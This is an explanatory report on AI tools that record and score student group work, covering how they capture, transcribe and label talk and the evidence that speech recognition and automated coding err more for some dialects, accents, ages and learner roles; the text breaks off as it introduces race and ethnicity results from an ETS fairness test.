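# Fairness and privacy risks of AI systems that monitor student collaboration

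## What do these systems record, and how do they score group work?

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about learners to understand or improve learning. Collaboration analytics applies it to group work, examining who speaks, moves, writes or responds, and how. Multimodal learning analytics combines sensor data, such as audio, video, position or heart rate, with computer logs. Researchers were already doing all of this before ChatGPT, but slowly, because trained people had to read transcripts and label remarks by hand. Language models can now do much of that labelling, and commercial products have followed.

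Teachers are interested in these systems because they can't listen to every group at once. With eight groups in a room, a teacher who circulates constantly hears each one for an eighth of the time at best. For *Walking through Discussions*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) observed five 45-minute classes and interviewed experienced instructors about moving between groups. One instructor said that while listening to Group A, they would miss an argument or a complete silence in Groups B and C. Instructors also complained that when they reached a stalled group, they didn't know what had already been discussed, so they had to interrupt the students' thinking to ask for a recap.

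Grading is another motive for monitoring group work. In OpenAI's interview *Opening the Black Box of Group Work*, Scott Dyreng, an accounting professor at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes lecturers who teach several sections and then try to remember who contributed once they are back in the office. Students who ask why their participation mark was low get a vague answer.

Most available systems follow the same sequence of steps. They record what students do, identify who is speaking, transcribe the speech, sort the text into categories, add up the results and display a chart or a score. An error at one step carries into all the later ones. Each step also relies on an assumption that may hold for most students but not for a few.

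### Capture: a nursing ward with sensors

A system from Monash University in Australia shows the whole sequence. *FATE in MMLA* (Jin, Echeverria and colleagues, 2024) describes how third-year nursing students practise teamwork in a mock ward. (The initials stand for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in multimodal learning analytics.) The ward has four patients, one of whom is getting worse. Two students take the handover as primary nurses, two more come in as secondary nurses, and a teacher plays the doctor whom the team eventually calls. The exercise lasts 20 to 30 minutes. Straight afterwards, the teacher leads a debrief with four charts on display, which the researchers designed with nursing teachers over nine months. The researchers captured data from 60 teams.

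Each student wore a wireless headset microphone and carried a positioning sensor in a belt bag. The sensor logged x-y coordinates and the direction the student's body faced. A 180-degree camera filmed the room, and teachers tagged important moments with an observation tool. The charts identified students by role colour instead of name, with red and blue for the primary nurses and green and yellow for the secondary nurses.

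Other systems collect less data or collect it differently. Text chat is the easiest source because it is already written and identifies the sender. Shared documents leave a log of who opened or changed what. *AI-Driven Contribution Evaluation and Conflict Resolution* (2025), which proposes software to investigate workload disputes in student teams, reviews one scoring method that combines classmates' rankings with a count of each student's digital accesses. Duke put microphone arrays in classroom ceilings, and Dyreng also required teams to upload audio of their own meetings. *From Complexity to Parsimony* (Yan, Gašević and colleagues, 2024), another study by the Monash team in a similar mock ward, went further by adding wristbands that measured heart rate.

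These systems treat missing data as missing activity. Yan and colleagues had to discard all the skin-conductance readings from the wristbands, probably because the electrodes lost contact as students moved. A single faulty microphone is harder to spot, and it makes its wearer look quiet. One student in the nursing course found a teammate missing from a chart. Written records have a similar weakness, because a student who types slowly, or who works out an idea aloud while someone else types, leaves little trace.

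### Who said it, and what they said

Telling speakers apart is easy when every student wears a microphone. The nursing system runs each recording through a voice activity detector, a program that decides whether each slice of sound contains speech. This assumes that each headset picks up only its wearer, which may not be true in a crowded ward.

Identifying who is speaking is harder when a whole table shares one microphone. MobileGroupVis, a phone-based prototype by Sun and colleagues, cuts each group's audio into five-second windows and compares the speech with voiceprints that students registered beforehand, accepting a match only above a set level of confidence. If a student's voice differs that day from the registered sample, or resembles a neighbour's, the system could therefore miss some of their remarks or credit them with someone else's. In a system tried at Duke, students check into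 a seat with an app, and the software matches the seats to the locations of sounds picked up by a ceiling microphone array. This works as long as students sit where they checked in and speak loudly enough for the array to hear them. Identifying speakers is simpler in online meetings. *An AI Best Practice for B-Schools* (2024), an article from the business-school accreditor AACSB about a commercial discussion platform, says that AI can identify each speaker as long as students share a virtual space.

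The nursing system then transcribes the voiced stretches with Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the transcript gets two wrong and drops one, the rate is 30 per cent. A teacher can learn little from an average rate unless the errors fall evenly across speakers, and this step relies on that assumption. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by having people transcribe the audio, which a school with hundreds of groups cannot do.

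Sun and colleagues split the audio into five-second segments because shorter ones often cut speakers off mid-utterance and longer ones delayed the teacher's display. Students who pause to search for a word are presumably the most likely to have an utterance split across two segments.

### Sorting talk into categories

Before the software can count anything in a transcript, it must sort each utterance into a category from a list called a coding scheme. An automated coder, either a trained classifier or a language model working from written instructions, does this sorting in place of a human rater.

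Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT*, tested this at ETS, the American testing organisation. One of their schemes has five categories, shown here with messages from a team that was comparing options and had to agree on a ranking:

| Category | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining communication | Greetings, emotional reactions, technical chat, anything that fits nowhere else | "Yuck!" |
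| Staying on task | Watching the time, steering the team | "2 minutes left" |
| Eliciting information | Asking others for facts, goals or opinions | "What does everyone say?" |
| Sharing information | Giving facts, strategies or opinions | "B sounds good for food" |
| Acknowledging | Agreeing, disagreeing, building on an idea, proposing a compromise | "That's what I had" |

The researchers gave several GPT models a prompt containing the goal, the coding scheme, about ten expert-written examples for each category, and the input and output format. This saved labelling work because nobody had to train a classifier on thousands of labelled messages first. Older methods needed people to code 10 to 25 per cent of a dataset before a machine could code the rest.

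To check such a coder, researchers compare it with a person. Suppose a human and a model both sort the same 100 messages into "on-task" and "off-task". The human marks 20 as off-task and the model marks 10. They agree on 8 of the off-task messages and on 78 of the on-task ones, so on 86 in all. But two raters who handed out labels at random in those proportions would already agree about 74 times in 100 (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

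kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Once chance is taken into account, the 86 per cent match is mediocre.

The F1 score is calculated for one category at a time, with the human's labels treated as correct. Of the 10 messages that the model called off-task, 8 were off-task, so its precision is 0.8. It found 8 of the 20 off-task messages, so its recall is 0.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53. The same model's F1 for on-task messages is 0.92. Reporting only the on-task score leaves out the off-task label, which is the one most likely to get a student into trouble.

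Hao and colleagues ran five tasks with roughly 1,500 chat messages each. Three used the five-category scheme. Two science tasks used an older scheme with four categories (sharing ideas, negotiating ideas, regulating problem solving, maintaining communication). GPT-4o did best overall, and the kappas for it came out like this:

| Task | Categories | Two human raters | Human and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
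| Condensation (science) | 4 | 0.779 | 0.576 |
| Volcano (science) | 4 | 0.685 | 0.604 |
| Negotiation | 5 | 0.527 | 0.612 |
| Letter-to-Number (logic puzzle) | 5 | 0.739 | 0.728 |
| Decision-Making | 5 | 0.683 | 0.694 |

With the five-category scheme, the model agreed with the expert rater about as well as a second human did, and better on the negotiation task. With the four-category scheme, it did clearly worse than the second human. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the four-category scheme, which is older and came mainly from theory. They found that scientific vocabulary explained only part of the gap, although the model's kappa dropped to 0.179 on the 127 volcano messages that contained scientific terms. The older scheme is a plausible cause, but this is not proved, because no task was coded with both schemes and the science tasks used pairs while the others used teams of four. Adding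 examples of past mistakes to the prompt raised the volcano result to 0.637 but did not improve the condensation result.

These figures may not apply to schools. The participants came from the crowdsourcing sites Mechanical Turk and Prolific and typed their messages, so the test involved neither classrooms nor speech. The newest model tested dates from January 2025, so the figures are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

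Coding rests on the assumption that a remark does the same job whoever makes it. In the ETS examples for the four-category scheme, "Sounds good to me, i think molecules are always moving" counts as negotiating ideas. A bare "Yeah" a moment later counts as maintaining communication, the category for social talk, even though the scheme's definition lists agreement under negotiating. A student who tends to agree in one word would get fewer marks for reasoning than one who agrees at length, even if the automated coder matched the human coder perfectly.

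### From labels to charts

The nursing system turns its data into four charts, and the rules behind them are simple enough to state in full.

A bar chart of students' priorities is based only on their positions. Every second, the software assigns each student one of five behaviours: working with others on the deteriorating patient, working with others on the remaining patients, working alone on either, or moving between beds. Students count as collaborating if they stay within 10 metres of each other for more than 10 seconds. Ten metres would cover most of a four-bed room and may be a slip, since Yan and colleagues give one metre for the same rule in their study. The two distances would produce very different charts from the same lesson. Because the chart ignores speech, a one-metre rule would count two nurses working silently side by side as collaborating, and a nurse calling instructions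 across the ward as working alone.

The ward map also shows speech. It divides the floor plan into hexagons and fills them with a student's colour according to how much that student spoke there, leaving a hexagon empty if nobody spoke. A third chart draws each person as a circle, larger the longer they talked, with arrows to the people they talked to. When a student speaks while standing close to another, with their bodies turned towards each other, the software assumes the other student is the listener. The arrow is thicker for longer exchanges.

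Only the last chart is based on what the team said. Jin and colleagues coded each utterance with a scheme for healthcare teamwork, which allows several codes per utterance. They then drew lines between codes that appeared in the same stretch of dialogue. A thick line means that two codes, such as questioning and acknowledging, often appeared together. The chart describes the team as a whole, so two members can produce it while the other two say nothing.

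Adding up amounts this way makes sense only if more is better, or at least if amounts are comparable between people. They are not comparable in the nursing exercise, because the secondary nurses enter later and have other duties. A well-run team should therefore produce smaller circles for them.

The length of the time slice is also a judgement. Yan and colleagues combined position, speech and heart rate in 60-second slices, because in ten-second slices the signals that arrive every second would have outweighed the speech data. A statistical method then grouped the slices into four recurring patterns, which the researchers named. "Solitary Engagement" describes a student who works alone on the less urgent patients, with a raised heart rate, and doesn't talk. A student whose team had asked them to look after those patients would get this label for following the team's plan.

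MobileGroupVis condenses the result further, showing each group on the teacher's phone as one small symbol that combines word count, intensity of interaction and drift from the topic. It is meant to point out "anomalous" groups, such as those that have been silent for a long time, but a group may also be silent because its members are reading or thinking.

### Feedback is one thing, a grade another

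How the charts are used matters as much as the accuracy of any step in making them. In the nursing course, they prompt a conversation. If a circle is too small, the student can say that the microphone failed, and the teacher was there to see what happened. If the charts were used for grading, a person who later read the grade in a gradebook would see neither the chart nor the ten-second rule. When Jin and colleagues raised the idea of assessment, eight of the 14 students they interviewed thought it would be unfair to use the charts that way.

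Several research systems give students feedback instead of scores. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Community Builder (CoBi) AI Partner* uses speech recognition to find moments that express a class's negotiated agreements about how to work together, then turns those moments into pictures for the class to reflect on. At Duke, teams got about three pages after each recorded meeting, with each person's share of the talk and suggestions such as asking a quiet member more questions. Dyreng says the point was "not to score people". In one team of five, a single student had spoken for about half the time.

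But the same technology can do either job, and the Duke project grew out of a wish to assess participation better. Before class, the professor also got a report, based on 15 hours of meetings by 15 teams, that suggested which students to call on. To assess participation, the software makes several calls to OpenAI's models and combines their answers by vote. Voting catches answers that vary from one run to the next, but it doesn't correct a mistake about a student that all the calls share.

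*CLARA* (2026), a research system that rates discussion transcripts on seven dimensions of collaboration, comes closer to scoring. The paper reports that the ratings fall within the range of disagreement among experts. That is a reasonable standard for feedback but less reassuring for grades, because a student's result could depend on which expert or model did the rating.

### Products in use in 2026

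Breakout Learning is the clearest example of a commercial product that scores spoken group discussion. Students meet by video in groups of three to six, watch a scenario and discuss it. According to Fortune, the platform transcribes the discussion in real time, applies a grading rubric to the transcript and sends the results to the professor. Breakout Learning's *Quarterly Product Updates Q4 2025* (2025) lists three criteria that the rubrics now cover: reasoned position and evidence, peer engagement, and critical thinking. During the session, the platform nudges students who talk too little or too much. It also gives a "Group Balance Score" based on minutes spoken, according to the company's *Introducing the Latest Product Updates*.

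Breakout Learning gives students a report showing talk time, the percentage of the session with the camera on, and numerical and written assessments, according to *From Chalkboard to Chatbot* (Birkinshaw, Raz and Walters, 2026), a review of 14 AI teaching tools for Ivey Business School in Canada. A notice on the report says that it is not itself a grade, that it may get details such as gender wrong, and that the instructor decides the final grade. However, the company's *Quarterly Product Updates Q1 2026* (2026) says that the rubrics by default "power the Contribution portion of a student's score". It also describes faster syncing of grades into Canvas and Brightspace, where many universities keep their gradebooks, and says that instructors will soon be able to change the weights of the rubric's parts. The defaults apply until an instructor changes them. Birkinshaw and colleagues found no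 statement of how the platform weights or calibrates its scores.

Fortune names the business schools at UCLA and New York University as users of Breakout Learning, and the company features a Michigan State course, BUS200, with an annual enrolment of nearly 1,200. These are the company's showcase customers, and they do not show how many people use the platform overall. The company also quotes Olav Sorenson, a UCLA professor who chairs its academic advisory board, as saying that students who used the platform did about one standard deviation better on a midterm. He was comparing users with non-users, who may have differed to begin with.

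Soapbox, which Birkinshaw and colleagues also reviewed, pairs two students for a timed live debate. AI transcribes the debate without taking part, then gives each student an overall score with a reason for every criterion. Instructors set the criteria and weights and decide whether students see the score. Several institutions in the United States and Canada use it.

Automated scoring is further along for written discussion. On Perusall, students comment on a shared reading and answer one another. A machine-learning model rates each comment for thoughtfulness, quality and effort, and Perusall says that instructors choose whether the ratings count and can override them. Boston College's *Automatic Scoring*, a guide for its own teachers, notes that automatic grading is on by default. The score can also include upvotes and active time, according to Perusall (2026), so reading speed may affect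 a student's score regardless of what the student writes. In July 2026 the company added summaries of a class's comments, sorted by theme, according to UCLA's *Perusall Enhancement* (2026). Instructure, which makes Canvas, describes a comparable feature in *Introducing Discussion Insights*. The tool rates how relevant each student's reply is to the topic and gives its reasons, with the aim of speeding up grading.

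Among the systems for groups who sit together in a room, MobileGroupVis, CLARA, CoBi and the Monash ward are research prototypes. So is a project led by Shamya Karumbaiah at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which gives teachers in the Arcadia school district real-time feedback on small-group discussions. MobileGroupVis has had two case studies in live classes. None of the commercial products described here tracks position or heart rate. Duke's system falls between a research prototype and a commercial product. A school built it for its own use, tried it in one classroom and then two, and raised money to equip every classroom in the business school by autumn 2026, for any faculty member who wants it.

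## Does speech recognition transcribe all students equally well?

A system that scores what students say must first turn their speech into text, so a student whose speech it transcribes badly is at a disadvantage before scoring begins. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best recognisers have error rates on standard tests of around 2 per cent for read speech and 5 to 12 per cent for spontaneous speech, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for the best systems of 2005. Those tests use curated recordings, whereas in a classroom several children talk at once, a few feet from other groups doing the same.

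### How the error rate works

Researchers work out the word error rate by lining up the recogniser's transcript with a person's and counting the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A student might say of a teammate, "he be coming to our meetings late". In African American English, this "be" is habitual, so the sentence means that the teammate regularly comes late. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that recognisers make more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". It gives the example of "be comin'" being transcribed as "became". With that error, the student's sentence would become "he became to our meetings late", which has one substitution ("became"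 for "be") and one deletion ("coming"). Two errors in seven spoken words give an error rate of 2/7, or 29 per cent.

A recogniser might instead produce "he is coming to our meetings late". This has one substituted word, a word error rate of 14 per cent, which looks like a better result. But the sentence now describes a single occasion, and it reads smoothly, so a teacher has no reason to doubt it.

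The measure can also exceed 100 per cent, because invented words count as errors. It gives every word the same weight, although *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* reports that error remains high for names and technical terms, which are often the words that show whether a student understood the task. Finally, it counts any departure from the human transcript as an error, even where the transcript is wrong. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 papers, lists annotation among the places where bias enters, since annotators who don't know the dialect may mislabel its forms. If a transcriber changed "he be coming" to "he is coming", a recogniser that got the words right would be marked wrong.

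### Group talk in classrooms

Speech recognisers did poorly in the first careful tests on real group work. In 2022, Southwell, Pugh and colleagues tested three of them on 32 five-minute recordings of 30 middle-school students, who were learning to program sensors in groups of two to four (*Challenges and Feasibility of Automatic Speech Recognition for Modeling Student Collaborative Discourse*). Each table had one microphone costing about $100. The word error rate was 0.84 for Google, 0.91 for Rev.ai and 0.95 for IBM Watson. Most errors were deletions, with Google missing 56 per cent of the words and the other two missing 72 per cent. When one student asked "no do i put it in there", none of the three returned any words.

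Cao, Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Errors*, studied 30 students in the same kind of lesson. Google's error rate was 0.822 and Whisper's was 0.847. Google returned nothing for 38 per cent of utterances. Whisper did so for 12 per cent, but it added more than one wrong word for every four that students spoke. On a participation chart, Google's errors would make students look quieter than they were, while Whisper's would credit them with words they never said.

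These averages slightly overstate the share of words transcribed wrongly, because both teams calculated an error rate for each utterance before averaging. A missed one-word answer such as "yes" therefore counts as a 100 per cent error. When Cao and colleagues pooled the words by part of speech, Whisper's error rate was between 0.52 and 0.71 for every category except proper names.

Error rates reported since then are much lower. The recogniser in *SimClass* (2025), trained on simulated classroom noise and real lessons, had an error rate of about 20 per cent on one set of classroom recordings and 29 per cent on another. In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026), Whisper transcribed teachers in English-language lessons with an error rate of 16 per cent. That figure is a poor guide to how well it transcribes students, because teachers are adults who are used to addressing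 a room.

Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, measured that difference directly. They tested six systems on seven online sessions, about three and a half hours in all, in which English-speaking learners practised Spanish with instructors and tutors. The best system, Meta's Muse, had an overall error of 15.6 per cent. Splitting the figure by role gives a different picture (error rates in per cent):

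| System | Instructors | Learners | Learners' rate ÷ instructors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom captions | 29.0 | 54.3 | 1.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 28.2 | 50.9 | 1.8 |
| MOSS, as released | 21.8 | 38.8 | 1.8 |
| MOSS, adapted to these classes | 13.5 | 24.0 | 1.8 |
| Muse | 12.8 | 22.9 | 1.8 |

The best system makes less than half as many errors as the worst for both learners and instructors, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates barely changes. The overall error rate doesn't show this gap because instructors do most of the talking. Learners produced only about a quarter of the words in the classes that the team used to adapt its models. Learners also hesitate, repeat themselves and switch between languages, and the recognisers did worse on turns that were wholly or partly in English. Bilingual students who switch languages in group work may well have the same problem.

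Researchers have studied face-to-face group talk less. Sun and Liu, in *Exploring ASR and Large Audio Language Models for Transcribing Peer Discourse* (2025), had 38 groups of Chinese university students record themselves on their phones, then analysed five samples closely. Whisper worked even in moderate noise. Audio language models, which take in sound and answer in text, often invented content. Transcripts of reflective discussion were better than those of quick technical talk full of numbers and English terms. Sun and Liu rightly call their results exploratory, given the small sample.

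Error rates for classroom speech have dropped from over 80 per cent to between 15 and 30 per cent, but the conditions changed along with the software. Kellert and colleagues' learners were on Zoom, the 16 per cent figure is for teachers' speech, and the SimClass figures cover classroom recordings as a whole. A school would have to test for itself how well a current recogniser transcribes twelve-year-olds around a shared microphone.

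### Dialect and accent

The evidence on dialect comes from outside classrooms, mostly from interviews and reading tasks. In the best-known study, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that five commercial recognisers averaged error rates of 35 per cent for African American speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, ran a smaller and more controlled test in the Pacific Northwest. Sixteen adults, four from each of four ethnic groups, read words inside a fixed phrase, "write ___ today". All were native English speakers from the same region. The error rates, in per cent, were:

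| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| White | 14 | 7 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Chicano | 24 | 13 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Yakama | 24 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

White speakers had the lowest error rate on every system, although African American speakers matched them on IBM's. The choice of product mattered as much as the speaker's group. Amazon's worst result, for Chicano speakers, was better than Apple's best. The tests date from 2022 and included only four speakers per group, so the table is weak evidence of how these companies' current products perform.

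Scott and colleagues conclude that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, remains a primary source of the bias. Mojarad and Tang reach a different conclusion. They studied two dialect features in 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers, taken from a collection of interviews with African Americans. The grammatical feature is the omission of "is" or "are", as in "they walking too fast". The pronunciation feature is the loss of the last consonant in a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes'". Using five openly available recognisers, they compared utterances that had the feature with utterances that could have had it but didn't.

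Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate by 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points on all five systems. Dropping the consonant raised it by at most 3.2 points, and for four of the systems the effect disappeared once the researchers counted each utterance once. The word with the dropped consonant was still more likely to be transcribed incorrectly. When both features occurred, their effects added up, with no sign that one made the other worse.

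The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scott and colleagues had speakers read single words inside a fixed phrase, so differences in grammar could not have caused any errors. Mojarad and Tang checked for missing "is" and "are" by hand but used software to identify dropped consonants. The software agreed with one human annotator on 64 per cent of cases and with the other on 41 per cent. Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so pronunciation may matter more than Mojarad and Tang's results suggest.

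Their recognisers were also small or old, with overall error rates between 28.5 and 56.4 per cent, and a current commercial product would probably have smaller gaps in absolute terms. But a more accurate model did not reliably have a smaller gap. The larger of two wav2vec 2.0 models had a lower overall error rate than the smaller one (42 against 48 per cent), yet omitting "is" or "are" raised its error rate by 13.0 points, compared with 11.1 for the smaller model.

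In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether progress alone will close the gap. They ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English in many accents. For each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It narrowed significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again with the newest releases. One release did 65 points worse than its predecessor on English with a Nkore accent, from Uganda.

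Choosing the worst accent each time overstates the gap a typical speaker would experience, and most of the recordings are of people reading aloud. Still, Metzger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the pattern, which is that developers test every release on standard American English and so notice if it gets worse. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accent. If a school's vendor switches to a newer recogniser in the middle of the year, average accuracy could therefore improve while some students' transcripts get worse.

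Error rates also don't measure the effort speakers make to be understood. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects, such as African American speakers in Atlanta and Native American speakers in Tucson. Many described over-pronouncing words or switching dialect to be recognized, and some blamed themselves when the technology failed, even though they knew its makers had not designed it for them. These were adults using everyday voice technology. A student who did the same in a recorded discussion would also have to think about the task and talk to classmates.

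### Age

Children's speech is harder to transcribe than adults', whatever their dialect. Their voices are higher and vary more, and they stumble and restart more often. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *ChildVox*, a set of benchmark tests on children's sounds and speech, that studies have repeatedly found that recognisers trained on adults perform substantially worse on children.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the microphone. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error of 14.7 per cent for adults and 15.0 per cent for children in American preschools where both wore microphones. A second study found 12 per cent for adults and 18 per cent for children aged three to five. These error rates are remarkably low for such young speakers, though the first study's recordings are private, so others can't check its results. Southwell and colleagues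 considered individual microphones for their middle-school students but decided against them, partly because students might find them intrusive. One way to make transcripts fairer is therefore to have children wear microphones, at some risk to their privacy.

Retraining a recogniser on children's speech also helps. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) reports that it cut error by 36 to 55 per cent in relative terms, with the smallest model improving most. The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle With Children's Voices* reprints 2023 results for a large Whisper model. Retraining cut its error from 25 to 12 per cent for American children talking to a science tutor, from 35 to 4 per cent for Italian children speaking English and from 78 to 31 per cent for German children. Before retraining, its error for adults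 reading aloud was 5 per cent. British children, who are native speakers, started at 74 per cent and Swedish children at 30, which suggests that the recordings themselves account for much of the variation. Retraining also requires someone to collect recordings of children with accurate transcripts.

### How missing words become an unfair share

Suppose two students work together and each says 100 words. The recogniser drops 20 per cent of Ana's words and 40 per cent of Ben's, so the transcript has 80 words from Ana and 60 from Ben. A chart of their contributions shows:

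Ana: 80 / (80 + 60) = 57 per cent
Ben: 60 / (80 + 60) = 43 per cent

If speech recognition misses more of one student's words than another's, two students who talked equally will appear to have talked different amounts. For example, suppose four students talk equally, and the system misses 20 per cent of the words from three of them and 40 per cent from the fourth. The fourth student's share of the conversation will be measured as 20 per cent instead of 25.

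The example is hypothetical and assumes that all the errors are deletions. A substitution doesn't change the word count, so a student could have a 40 per cent error rate and still get full credit for talking, even though much of the content is wrong. An insertion raises the count. Two students with the same word error rate can therefore end up with different shares, so a school needs more than a vendor's overall error rate to judge a talk-share chart.

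The distortion shrinks as recognisers improve, even if one student's error rate stays nearly twice the other's. If every error is again counted as a deletion, Muse's error rates of 13 per cent for instructors and 23 per cent for learners would give a split of 53 to 47 between two students who spoke equally. A teacher might reasonably ignore that difference, but a platform that compares each student with a fixed threshold will still take it into account.

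Southwell and colleagues found that speech recognisers were less likely to delete words from longer utterances. A student who speaks in bursts of two or three words would therefore have a larger share of their words left out of the transcript than one who speaks at length, even if both have the same accent and sit the same distance from the microphone.

Some products measure speaking time instead of counting words, as Breakout Learning does for its balance score. This calculation doesn't depend on transcription, but the software still has to work out who is speaking. *Multi-Stage Speaker Diarization for Noisy Classrooms* (2025) found that short stretches of student speech caused most of the errors in identifying speakers, while errors for teachers were spread evenly across long and short stretches. Either method may disadvantage students who speak briefly.

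### Do the labels survive the errors?

Imperfect transcripts may still be good enough for most of these systems, which don't need every word to detect whether a student was, say, negotiating or wandering off topic. That may be clear even from a garbled sentence. Southwell and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which the recogniser had an error rate of 0.78, yet a classifier of collaboration skills lost only 14 per cent of its performance. In their own recordings, transcription errors affected the collaboration labels about half as much as measures of a sentence's meaning.

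Cao and colleagues tested this more fully. They trained models on human transcripts, ran them on automatic ones and calculated how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. A detector of talk about classroom activity kept 88 to 94 per cent of its advantage on Google's transcripts, the most encouraging figure in the study. But that advantage was small to begin with. Even on perfect transcripts, the detector's F1 score was 0.42, against 0.26 for guessing. A detector of students responding to each other's ideas started with a larger advantage, 0.69 against 0.32, but kept only 64 to 72 per cent of it.

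In *Dude, where's my utterance?*, Venkatesha, Bradford and Blanchard (2025) studied ten groups of three people working out the weights of blocks. They also let software decide where each utterance began and ended, a step that Southwell's and Cao's teams had done by hand. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score for the labels fell from 0.744 with human transcripts and boundaries to 0.679 with automatic ones, which Venkatesha and colleagues regard as a small loss. For remarks that keep a team functioning, the score fell further, from 0.720 to 0.616.

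The number of utterances also fell by 26.5 per cent, from 2,482 to 1,824, because the software ran separate remarks together. A merged remark keeps the labels of all the remarks in it, so the teacher can still see that the group negotiated but may no longer be able to see who did it. Venkatesha and colleagues acknowledge that teachers need to know who said what. The same problem appears in Southwell and colleagues' mock-up of a teacher's dashboard, which underestimated how much two students had done to build shared knowledge when it used Google's transcript instead of the human one.

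So the reply holds up fairly well for a summary of the group and much less well for a score attached to a student. It also rests on averages over all speakers. None of these three studies reports whether the labels survived equally well for students with different dialects or first languages, and if one student's transcript has twice as many errors as another's, there is no reason to expect that they did. (Labelling models may also treat students unequally when the transcript is perfect, which researchers can test on typed chat.)

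### Who was in the sample?

Southwell and colleagues appear to offer direct evidence of fairness. They split the variation in error into parts due to the utterance, the student and the recording session. Differences between students accounted for at most about 3 per cent of the variation, and differences between sessions for at most about 5 per cent. They took this as a sign that the recognisers performed consistently across voices.

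However, a gap between groups can be large even if it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose every utterance is a single word, and a recogniser deletes 46 per cent of the words spoken by half the class and 66 per cent of those spoken by the other half. This 20-point gap is plainly unfair, but it accounts for only 4 per cent of the total variation, because each word is either there or missing and so the results for individual utterances vary widely. Utterances in the study averaged four or five words, so the same gap would account for a larger share of the variation. But the recognisers often dropped whole utterances, and a dropped utterance affects the variation in the same way as a single missing word.

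The sample of students is the larger problem. All 30 had the same teacher in one suburban district, and they and their parents had consented to the study. The researchers kept only stretches of recording with at least 20 words, which left out the quietest groups. Neither Southwell's team nor Cao's had information about individual students' backgrounds, so neither could compare results across demographic groups. Both instead report figures for the district, which was 62 per cent White, 30 per cent Hispanic and 1 per cent Black. A sample of 30 with those proportions would include 0.3 Black students on average.

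Southwell and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They suggest that transcription accuracy may have differed so little between students partly because the sample was unrepresentative. They recommend deliberately recruiting more non-native speakers and students from non-dominant cultures until transcripts are as accurate for them as for everyone else.

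## Do the models that label talk and attention work equally well for every group?

Typed chat needs no speech recognition, so researchers can use it to test a labelling model for group bias without transcription errors affecting the result. A model has group bias if it agrees with human raters more often for some demographic groups than for others.

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran this test at ETS in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*. They had already found that GPT-4o could apply a five-category scheme about as reliably as a second human rater. They then used the same model and scheme to test whether the result held for men and women and for four racial and ethnic groups.

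### How the ETS test worked

The researchers recruited 431 adults through Prolific and put them in online teams of four. Many people did more than one of the three tasks, which took about 40 minutes each. In the negotiation task, a team planned a fundraising event. Each option was worth different amounts to different members, and if they failed to agree, nobody got anything. In the decision-making task, each member knew only some of the facts about several apartments, and the team had to choose one. In the letter-to-number task, the team worked out which number each letter stood for by proposing sums.

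The teams typed 8,479 messages. Two trained people coded each one, and the researchers treated one of the coders as the expert. GPT-4o coded the same messages using the kind of prompt the researchers had used before. The prompt didn't state anyone's race or gender, so any difference between groups had to come from what people typed.

Hao and colleagues adapted three checks from the literature on automated essay scoring:

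1. Does GPT-4o choose the same label as the expert equally often for each group?
2. Within each group, is the kappa between GPT-4o and the expert as high as the kappa between the two humans?
3. Does GPT-4o agree with the second human equally often for each group?

For the first and third checks, the researchers used a mixed-effects model rather than pooling each group's messages and comparing the percentages that match, because messages from the same person or team aren't independent. Someone who types in fragments may produce 20 ambiguous messages in a row, and a team that jokes a lot makes all four members harder to code. The model uses the writer's group to estimate the chance that each message matches, with a separate adjustment for each person and team. One hard-to-code person is then less likely to be mistaken for a difference between groups. A second version also includes the task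 and lets the difference between groups vary from task to task.

The model's output lists 538 people although only 431 took part, so the model seems to have counted anyone who did two tasks as two people. This makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is.

### What the ETS team found

Gender made no significant difference to the rate of agreement, with an estimated gap of about one percentage point. Kappa between the expert and GPT-4o was 0.654 for men and 0.685 for women. Kappa between the two humans showed a similarly small difference (0.647 for men and 0.679 for women).

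For race and ethnicity, the kappas across all three tasks were:

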